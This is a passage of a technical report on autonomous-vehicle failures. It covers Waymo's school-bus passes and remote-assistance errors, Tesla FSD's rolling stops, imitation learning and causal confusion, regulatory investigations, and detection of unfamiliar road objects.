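The school districts counted more cases than Waymo did. Austin's school district (Austin ISD, 2025) wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had documented 19 illegal passes since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo's figure of 12 is lower partly because it covers only citations, and not every illegal pass leads to one.

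Some of the passes probably had another cause. Atlanta's count starts four months before Waymo deployed the August release broadly. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that Austin's count starts in the first week of classes in August. Waymo wrote that its engineers had been analysing "increased rates" of these events, which implies that its cars had occasionally passed stopped school buses before. Fixing the conflict with the priority feature would not necessarily have stopped those earlier kinds of pass. Waymo says the November software also included other improvements around school buses but does not describe them.

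Austin ISD complained that five of its 19 cases came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which assured the district that software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the five cars may not have had it yet. This weakens the cases as evidence against the fix, but it suggests that Waymo's assurance was premature. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Education Week reports that in January the district was still asking for a halt at school times.

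None of these events led to a collision. Waymo argued in the recall report that the risk was limited because the car's sensors, and its ability to avoid people, remained fully functional while it passed a bus. Those abilities protect a child in plain view much better than one who runs out from behind the bus, whom the sensors can't detect until she appears. A car travelling at 20 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 5.7 metres to stop even if the brakes respond instantly, so it would hit a child who appeared 5 metres ahead. The law makes drivers wait because a child may appear too close for them to stop in time.

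### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after 17 November. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports an incident on 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin ISD's count had reached 24 by mid-January. The count rose by five in the eight weeks after the district's letter. Holidays took up perhaps three of those weeks, so the rate was about one per school week, compared with 1.5 before, a difference small enough to be chance.

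The best-documented of these events had little to do with the priority feature. The NTSB opened investigation HWY26FH007 in January 2026 and published a preliminary account in March. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January.

The bus was heading west and had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car travelling east on the other side of the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver went past in the other eastbound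 lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, followed by a fifth human driver.

The car's software nearly handled this correctly. It stopped the car and prompted a human agent to identify the school bus, but the agent wrongly answered "No." The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer or what the agent could see. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. Strobing lights are off for part of each cycle, so a still image could show them dark, though the stop arms would have remained visible. An agent who saw other cars driving past might also have assumed that the bus was not loading. These explanations are conjecture until the NTSB reports.

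It is also unclear why the car needed to send the question. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, by Lung and Carlson, reports that Waymo had met the school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo was still working on how its cars recognise a school bus's signals. The recall remedy would not help with recognition, since it instructs the car to remain stationary for a bus whose signals are active, and a car that receives a "No" has wrong information that they are inactive.

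A car can treat such an answer as a command or as evidence. Suppose that the software puts the probability that it is facing a school bus with active signals at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that remote staff give the wrong answer 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a "No" are

9 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16%. If passing a loading school bus is 100 times as harmful as waiting needlessly, the 1/(k + 1) threshold from the first section says that the car should proceed only when this probability is below about 1%. On these invented figures, it should stay put after the "No". For a single answer to justify driving on, the staff would have to be wrong no more than about once in 900 times. If the software had put the probability at only 50%, an error rate of 1% would do.

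The NTSB's account does not include the software's confidence or how Waymo's system weighs a human answer against its own perception. Waiting would have done little harm, because the car had no passenger and a school bus normally drives off once the children are aboard. Waymo could require a second opinion whenever a human answer contradicts what the cameras show, or keep the car stopped until the bus moves and involve a person only if that takes more than a few minutes.

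Before the event, in a letter of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) had asked Waymo to describe by 20 January the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for the software or a human to decide that a car can proceed. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the start of the investigation, which would mean 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB does not seem to have published further findings since March.

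### Late answers at San Francisco's dark traffic lights

Three weeks before the Austin event, Waymo's reliance on human answers had caused a different problem. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Torres (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

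Lung and Carlson say this happened because the lack of traffic lights confused the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the failure, gives a more specific explanation. Waymo's software has a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and the company says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm that it had made the safest choice. The failure caused a spike in these requests, a backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

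A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. Waymo has not published its figures, but suppose that ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a quick reply. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. A two-thirds rise in requests has lengthened the delay from seconds to minutes. Cars that stop to wait also create new obstacles. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to clear up if remote staff handle each car independently, since one may have to move before another can.

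Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars. Each request was reasonable for the car that made it, but the designers had no suitable behaviour for hundreds of cars sending requests at about the same time, which makes this a missing case. Waymo eventually paused its service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its longer-term remedy is to give the cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests.

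That remedy suits a dark junction better than a school bus. At the junction, a car that stops and then takes its turn is driving safely even if nobody has confirmed the choice, while a car that keeps waiting blocks traffic. At the bus in Austin, the car could have waited safely for a slow answer, but the quick one it got was dangerous. Designers who use human answers in a car's decisions therefore have to specify what the car does when an answer is wrong or never comes, and the right default depends on the situation. Cruise's car in 2023 had the wrong default, because it moved off without waiting for a reply.

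### NHTSA's second investigation

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a summary of the filing by a small news site, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing its fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports" (quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

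The filing shows that Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the November software fix, but not whether they did so less often. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and the meaning of "most" depends on the period it covers. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 after it. If NHTSA counted until autumn 2026, the 30 were spread over about nine months of school, and the monthly rate fell by two-thirds. If it stopped counting in January 2026, when Waymo's answers were due, the 30 happened within about two months, and the rate rose by half. Any growth in the fleet would complicate the comparison further.

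NHTSA has also not yet established what caused the later incidents. The causes could include a wrong answer from remote assistance, a failure to recognise the bus's signals or a remaining conflict with the priority feature, and each would need a different fix.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The wording suggests that citations continued for some time after the fix. If the claim is complete, it is still encouraging. Schools were in session for about five months between March and November, and at Austin's winter rate of one pass per school week, its buses would have recorded around 20 more. But citations undercount the passes. Bot Mutiny, which could not verify Waymo's claim, found only eight citations from Austin's school district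 in NHTSA's summary, although the district had documented at least 24 incidents.

### Do Waymo's cars pass school buses less often than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). To support this, he said that Waymo's cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses support the company's general claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. But crash rates across the fleet don't measure how often the cars obey a school bus's stop arm.

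Waymo has more relevant data. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the company does not appear to have published that comparison or its own cars' rate.

Human drivers set a low standard, with an estimated 42 million illegal passes of stopped school buses a year, according to Education Week. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about one pass for every 76,000 miles. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At the human rate, driving that much for the 13 weeks before Austin ISD's letter would have produced about 340 illegal passes. Austin and Atlanta had together recorded 25 by Waymo cars, some of them before those 13 weeks.

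This rough comparison favours Waymo even for the period when its software had the fault, but it probably overstates Waymo's advantage. The 25 cases come from two school districts that were looking for them, while Waymo drove many of its miles in other cities. Miles are also a poor measure of how often a car had the chance to pass a stopped school bus illegally. A fair test would divide the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped school buses each group of drivers encountered. In its letter of December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its vehicles had encountered.

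## Tesla's move from coded rules to learned driving

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its system for driving under a person's supervision. The software included a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass stop signs at certain junctions without halting. Tesla's engineers had written this behaviour deliberately, whereas Waymo's cars passed school buses a few years later because two reasonable behaviours conflicted.

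These junctions were all-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign and drivers take turns. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for the function:

1. The function was on in the car's FSD profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
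5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The car drove through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph if all seven conditions held, and otherwise came to a complete stop. The upper limit is 2.5 metres per second, so the engineers probably picked a round number in metric units.

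This is a clear case of wrong intent, because the software did what its designers had chosen, and traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, however quiet the junction. Cruise and Waymo gave no cause in the recall reports discussed above, but Tesla gave as the cause that the function "is designed to" let the car through without stopping. The conditions show that its engineers had thought about the danger and tried to limit it, and Tesla knew of no collisions.

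They also left less room for perception errors than a full stop would have. If the software failed to detect a cyclist, the fifth condition would still be met, whereas a full stop would give the cameras another second or two in which they might detect her. If the software mistook a two-way stop for an all-way stop, the car would roll out in front of drivers who had no stop sign.

Tesla met NHTSA about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided the next day to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla expected to start sending them the new software in early February.

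### What version 12 replaced

In early 2024 Tesla began releasing version 12 of FSD to American customers. Tesla claimed in the release notes that a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. *Evolution of Tesla's Driving Autonomy System* (Adrian, 2025) describes the new design as an end-to-end model.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, explained the change in October 2025 in an online post and a Honolulu keynote, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Tesla had kept separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug", as Understanding AI quotes him, but it found human values very hard to write as code. He also argued, in a passage that qwagrox reproduces, that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined.

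One of his examples is the choice between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, which he described as one of many "mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla closely. In a coded planner, a programmer would have to set one penalty for the splash and another for crossing the centre line, then vary both with the depth of the water, the view ahead and whether anyone was standing on the pavement. Human drivers make this choice without calculating it, and a network can learn from what they do.

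Tesla does not appear to have published a list of what remains coded, but the notes for version 15, which it began sending to early-access customers on 21 November 2026, give some hints. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the software now learns navigation from the routes that Tesla's fleet prefers, but only for the start and end of a trip. A conventional route planner presumably still handles the middle. Another new function slows the car when it detects a speed camera. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and doesn't slow there again. The count of two and the stored list look like hand-written logic, though a network probably detects the camera and may control the braking. Drivers can also choose between speed profiles, and the software that checks whether they are paying attention has a strictness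 setting, which Tesla has lowered for the faster profiles.

### How developers express intent to a network that copies people

Training a network to do what a human driver did in the same situation is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, developers look for the network parameters θ that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ · L(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is what the cameras recorded in clip i, aᵢ is what the driver did, and π_θ is the policy, meaning the network's choice of action for a given input. L measures how far the network's choice is from the driver's, and wᵢ sets how much the clip counts. The formula has no term for stop signs, so developers who want the car to stop fully have to train it to do so through the clips they choose and the weights they give them.

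Suppose that in 100 clips of quiet all-way stops, 80 drivers roll through at 4 mph and 20 stop completely. If every clip counts equally and L is the squared difference in speed, L is lowest at the average speed, so the network learns to cross at 3.2 mph. To bring that down to 0.5 mph, developers would have to give each full stop 28 times the weight of each roll. Modern networks can represent several possible behaviours instead of averaging them, but such a network would learn that rolling is the most likely behaviour. Developers could instead delete the 80 clips of rolling stops, which would leave a fifth of the data.

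After the policy has learned to imitate human drivers, developers can also correct it with rewards and penalties in simulation, as Waymo does. If rolling through a stop sign saves two seconds and each second saved is worth one point, a penalty of more than two points for crossing the line without stopping should eliminate the habit. Tesla has disclosed little about how it weights clips or what it rewards, so outsiders can't tell which of these methods it uses at stop signs.

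For a time, Tesla asked drivers why they had taken over from the software. After each takeover, Version 14 showed them a menu with four options (parking, navigation, critical and other), which stayed on the screen until they answered. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners found this so irritating that they chose "critical" every time. If Tesla used the answers to select training clips, a clumsy parking attempt could have counted as much as a near miss.

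Version 15 has no such menu. Tesla claims that the new version improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold but does not explain how it counted them. If the earlier count included the menu answers, annoyed owners would have inflated it and made the improvement look larger.

### Copying habits that the law forbids

Elluswamy wrote that by training on human driving, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value". But the training clips record only what people do, which can differ from what they value. For example, many drivers who roll through stop signs would be angry to see someone else do it outside their children's school.

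Tesla removed a coded rolling stop in 2022, but a network trained on ordinary drivers can learn the same behaviour without anyone having decided on it. The learned version could also be more dangerous, because the coded one required seven conditions to be met, while a learned one might roll wherever people tend to, including at junctions with poor visibility or faster cross traffic. This would be closest to a rule conflict, since the designers would have set a full stop as the stated goal but rewarded a roll in training.

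A test of FSD in Belgium shows how hard it is to identify a copied habit from outside. The mobility organisation johanna.be ran the test, and Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* summarises the results. The car broke the speed limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. It also sped in 5 of 12 residential zones where children may legally play across the whole street. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to do so. On one drive, the human supervisor had to abort four attempts to pass the same cyclist.

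The speeding resembles human behaviour, but a wrong speed limit may have caused it. In 90% of the 30 km/h zones, the car's display showed a limit of 50, even when the software had correctly read a 30 sign moments earlier. If the driving network used the same wrong limit, it may have been following the limit it was given. The network may have learned to overtake cyclists from driving in places where this is legal, or Tesla may never have given it examples of cycle streets. In every cycle street tested, the software also failed to recognise the speed limit, so it may not have identified these roads as cycle streets.

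Designers can also give a car an unlawful habit on purpose. Tesla's new function, which slows the car for speed cameras, makes sense mainly when the car is speeding, perhaps because its driver has picked a fast profile. A car that always kept to the limit would have little reason to slow down.

### Learning the wrong cue

A network can also copy lawful driving by using the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking almost always occur together, so a network can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on, without responding to the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake.

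The three researchers tested the effect in video games by adding the player's previous action to the picture. Networks trained on these pictures predicted recorded play well but scored worse in the game than networks trained without the previous action. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the misleading cue was just as reliable in every recording. The researchers addressed the problem by finding out which inputs mattered, either by letting the network act or by asking the expert about selected situations.

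Driving networks are prone to a similar mistake because a car's recent motion predicts its next second of motion very well. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that end-to-end research models given the car's own speed relied mainly on it to plan a path on the nuScenes benchmark, and made little use of what the cameras detected. Most nuScenes scenes are simple, so a model could score well by continuing the car's current motion. The finding concerns research models tested on a weak benchmark, and Tesla trains on far more varied driving.

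The stop-sign data could produce a shortcut too. Suppose Tesla removes every rolling stop from its clips. In many of the remaining clips, the driver stopped because another car was crossing, and in relatively few the junction was empty. A network trained on them could learn to stop for crossing cars and largely ignore the sign. It would do well on most held-out clips, because they have the same bias, but it would drive through the stop sign when the junction was empty or when it failed to detect the other car. Engineers could test for this fault by removing the other traffic from a recorded junction in simulation and checking whether the car still stops.

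### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA has two main investigations of FSD on customers' cars and is considering a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis.

| | Traffic violations | Reduced visibility | School zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 7 October 2025 | 17 October 2024 | 9 October 2026 |
| Cars covered | FSD, supervised | FSD, supervised | Driverless taxis |
| Vehicles | 2,882,566 | 2,410,002 at first, then 3,203,754 | About 1,000 |
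| Incidents | 58 at opening | 9 by March 2026 | 4 at opening |
| Crashes | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Deaths | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Status in late 2026 | Preliminary evaluation, apparently still open | Engineering analysis since 18 March 2026; no recall found | Petition under review in October |

The first investigation concerns cars that break traffic law with FSD engaged, and it includes 14 crashes that injured 23 people. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two common types of event, in which the car either enters a junction against a red light or moves into an opposing lane. Six of the crashes reported under a federal order involved red lights. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car had stopped completely before entering the junction.

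Several incidents took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a cause specific to that place, such as the position of the signals or a map error, rather than random mistakes. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there, but does not describe how. Tesla could have corrected the map data for that junction, or retrained the network on clips from Joppa, which might also have changed how its cars behave at other junctions.

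A car that stops at a red light and then starts moving while the light is still red may have misread the signal. Or it may have learned a shortcut, such as starting when the car in the next lane starts, which usually works but fails when only that lane has a green arrow. The reports don't show which happened, and NHTSA does not sort them by software version.

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the crash order and 4 media reports. Tesla had to provide a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the software classified each signal and sign, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If the software had classified a light as red and the car still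 planned to enter the intersection, better signal detection alone would not fix the fault. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026 and do not appear to be public.

### Crashes in poor visibility

FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when glare or something in the air, such as dust, has degraded the camera images. The second investigation concerns whether that software works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

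The software didn't detect the vehicle and wrongly treated its view as adequate. Given those two wrong inputs, a planner would have driven on whether it was learned or coded. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before customers had version 12, so the change to learned driving can't explain it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update or when they had received it. The agency thinks its count of crashes may be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented the company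 from identifying crashes uniformly.

In its engineering analysis, NHTSA will assess whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The agency must conduct this analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

### With a driver and without one

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company had 1.7 million paying FSD customers by December 2026 (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*, 2026). Their cars have what the industry calls a Level 2 system, in which the driver stays responsible for obeying the law.

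NHTSA is investigating whether FSD sometimes acts too suddenly for the driver to prevent a violation. This matters in the red-light cases because a car that pulls away from a stop line at 2 m/s² covers 5 metres in 2.2 seconds, which may put its front in the path of crossing traffic. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has no particular reason to expect it to pull away.

Drivers also stop watching the road. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. If it was, Tesla's hazard detection failed, and so did its attention monitoring, much as Uber's reliance on an operator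 to watch the road failed in Tempe.

Tesla's driverless taxis meet the full definition of an automated driving system (ADS). Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the pilot service that Tesla started in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. In early 2026, Tesla said that cars there were running without a safety driver. On 3 September 2026, it began using a small number of Cybercabs commercially in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached conventional controls, such as a steering wheel and brake pedal. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified that they meet federal safety standards.

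A petition that NHTSA received later that month alleges that the taxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner supplied three video links. This evidence is thin, and the agency has only agreed to consider whether to investigate. But a Cybercab passenger has no brake pedal, while the driver of a supervised car that speeds past a school can brake, as the Belgian supervisor did behind the cyclist.

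The supervised fleet's record is an uncertain guide to how the taxis perform. Drivers in that fleet correct the software's mistakes, which makes it look better than it is by itself. The record also includes older cars, which may make the software look worse, since Musk has admitted that their computers will never run FSD unsupervised. The version 15 notes describe an image-processing network that FSD and the taxis share, so a weakness in detecting signs could affect both.

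### Which design handles a stop sign better?

Tesla argues that engineers can't write rules for every road, and much of what happens at an all-way stop supports this. A branch may hide the sign, and the painted line may have worn away. The driver may need to stop, creep forward until the view is clear and stop again, then work out who arrived first or respond to someone waving them through. The conditions for the 2022 function include the terms "relevant" and "sufficient visibility", and engineers would have needed much more code to define either. A network trained on thousands of junctions can learn creeping and turn-taking from examples.

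Tesla's argument is weakest for the behaviour that led to its recall. The legal requirement to stop is much easier to code, because it depends on the car's speed and the position of the line and doesn't vary with the kind of neighbourhood.

Critics of learned driving object that nobody can open the network and delete a rolling stop. In 2022 Tesla decided to disable its rolling-stop function, which it could identify precisely, ten days after its first meeting with NHTSA. To remove a learned rolling stop, Tesla would have to change the training clips, weights or penalties, retrain the network and test it again everywhere, because a stronger tendency to stop might also make the car halt at junctions where it should only give way.

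Engineers can't read such a policy, but they can measure its behavior with large enough tests. If a car makes 3,000 independent test stops without a roll, its developers can be 95% confident that the true rate of rolling stops is below about 0.1%. If Tesla's 1.7 million customers each passed five stop signs a day with FSD on, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 8,500 rolling stops a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, Tesla would need about three million stops without a roll, which is practical in simulation if the simulated junctions are realistic.

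Readable code also offers less protection than it seems to. The rolling stop was an explicit rule with a set speed, but only Tesla could read the code, and the company had approved it. The rule stayed in customers' cars for 15 months before the recall.

Company secrecy can be as much of an obstacle to explaining a crash as the network itself. Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was engaged. It is not clear from this whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. According to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, Tesla blacked out the narrative and the software version in reports of two other fatal crashes, which left the same question open.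 Logs could help show whether the Buena Vista car detected the sign, whatever kind of planner it had.

Version 15 may make such a diagnosis harder. Tesla says it has replaced the separate signals behind the driver's display with a picture that the end-to-end network generates. A stop sign in that picture would not show that the car's decision depended on the sign, as with the pedestrian at the kerb.

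Tesla could keep the learned approach and add a coded rule for stop signs. The network would choose where to slow, when to creep and when to take its turn, but the rule would keep the car from crossing the line until it had stopped. NHTSA could read that rule in a minute, though the rule would not help at a stop sign the software had failed to detect.

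## Experiments with unfamiliar objects and altered signs

In experiments, researchers put a chair in the lane or stickers on a sign, so they know what the software should recognise, whereas crash investigators have to reconstruct what it recognised.

### Why software may call a sofa a car

Many classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, an approach called closed-set classification. The network gives an object a raw score for every class on the list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

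pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the only classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and an object gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a sofa gets these scores, the software still reports a car with a probability of 67%, because there is no "none of these" class and the three probabilities must sum to one.

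Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which could help reveal unfamiliar objects. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, since only the differences between scores matter. A network may well give lower raw scores to a sofa, which resembles nothing in its training data, than to a real car, but the probabilities would not show this.

Many detectors add a "background" class or score each class separately, so every score can be low. The software may then ignore the sofa, which is no better if the sofa is in the lane. An "other" class helps only if the designers also give it suitable behaviour. Uber had not done this when its software kept changing the label for Herzberg in Tempe.

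Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, tested lidar networks on objects absent from their training data. The team placed items such as chairs and a computer monitor on quiet roads and drove towards them at up to 50 km/h. In one example, the network labelled a chair as "other-vehicle" with high certainty. It often misclassified large unfamiliar objects as vehicles or pedestrians, which the researchers attribute partly to the objects' familiar surroundings.

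A car would presumably avoid a chair that it misclassified as a vehicle. The mistake becomes dangerous if the software then predicts that the chair will drive away, much as Cruise's software predicted that the back of a bus would keep moving. Debris is also a common hazard. The researchers cite an estimate that it contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

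### Detecting what is not on the list

Open-set methods let the software label an object "unknown". One simple method flags an object if its highest raw score is below a limit. With a limit of 5, it would flag the sofa that scored 2 and accept a car that scored 12. Other methods train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, or train one network with an extra class made from the parts of the scene that annotators left unlabelled.

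All these methods work only if the network responds differently to unfamiliar objects. The chair in the STU test received a high raw score, so requiring a minimum score would not have flagged it.

Other detectors accept open-ended text. Their developers train them on images paired with text, so that the network can convert an image region and a written phrase into lists of numbers and measure how well the two match. CLIP is a widely used network of this type. An engineer can add "sofa" to the list of objects to detect by typing the word, without collecting thousands of labelled images of sofas.

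Somebody still has to put a suitable word on the list. If the list contains only "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the closest match for a sofa may again be "car". A catch-all phrase such as "object lying on the road" covers more objects, but it may also match a manhole cover or a shadow.

Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate whether each one is filled, without identifying the object. They use either a fixed formula or a trained network. In the formula version, each lidar sweep updates the odds. Suppose a cell starts with a 1% chance of being filled, or odds of 1 to 99, and each sweep that gets a laser return from it multiplies the odds by four. The probability is 39% after three such sweeps and 72% after four. At ten sweeps a second, four sweeps take 0.4 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 5 metres.

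Thin objects are harder to detect. If a chain returns a pulse in only one sweep out of three, and each sweep without a return halves the odds, the odds are back where they started after three sweeps and the cell never counts as filled. This may be relevant to Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, though Waymo has not said so.

The main drawback is that a plastic bag and a rock both appear as filled cells. Suppose one in 50 unidentified objects is dangerous to hit, and hitting a dangerous one is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop. By the 1/(k + 1) threshold from the first section, the car should stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1%. Here the probability is 2%, so the car should stop for all 50 objects, and 49 of the stops would be needless. A classifier that reliably recognised plastic bags could prevent most of those. Filled cells also don't show whether an object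 is about to move, although some methods estimate each cell's motion.

An older method finds nameless objects by deleting the lidar points that belong to the ground and grouping the rest. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that the deletion step is sensitive to its settings and loses many smaller objects. For example, it could delete the points from a plank lying flat on the road.

### Scores on road-anomaly tests

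Two public tests, Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021), shaped much of the research on finding unfamiliar objects in camera images. One part of Fishyscapes has street photographs with objects pasted in. Another part, Lost and Found, has 275 test images of real objects that researchers placed on roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan has 100 test images of unusual objects from the web and 382 of staged obstacles. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the objects in the web images were part of the original scenes but belong to none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a standard training dataset.

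The software scores every pixel for how unfamiliar it looks and flags those that score above a threshold. Researchers usually report two measures. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over the possible thresholds. The false-positive rate at 95% is the share of ordinary pixels that the software flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

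*OoDDINO* (2025) reports some of the best results on Lost and Found and compares them with a 2017 method that uses only the highest softmax probability. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP and focuses on the road area. The table lists their results alongside those of the best STU baseline. Each new method's developers measured its performance themselves, and scores from different tests are only roughly comparable.

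| Method | Test | Average precision | False-positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, camera | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 40.3% | 10.4% |
| *OoDDINO*, camera | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 93.1% | 0.06% |
| *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, camera | SegmentMeIfYouCan, web images | 92.8% | 2.9% |
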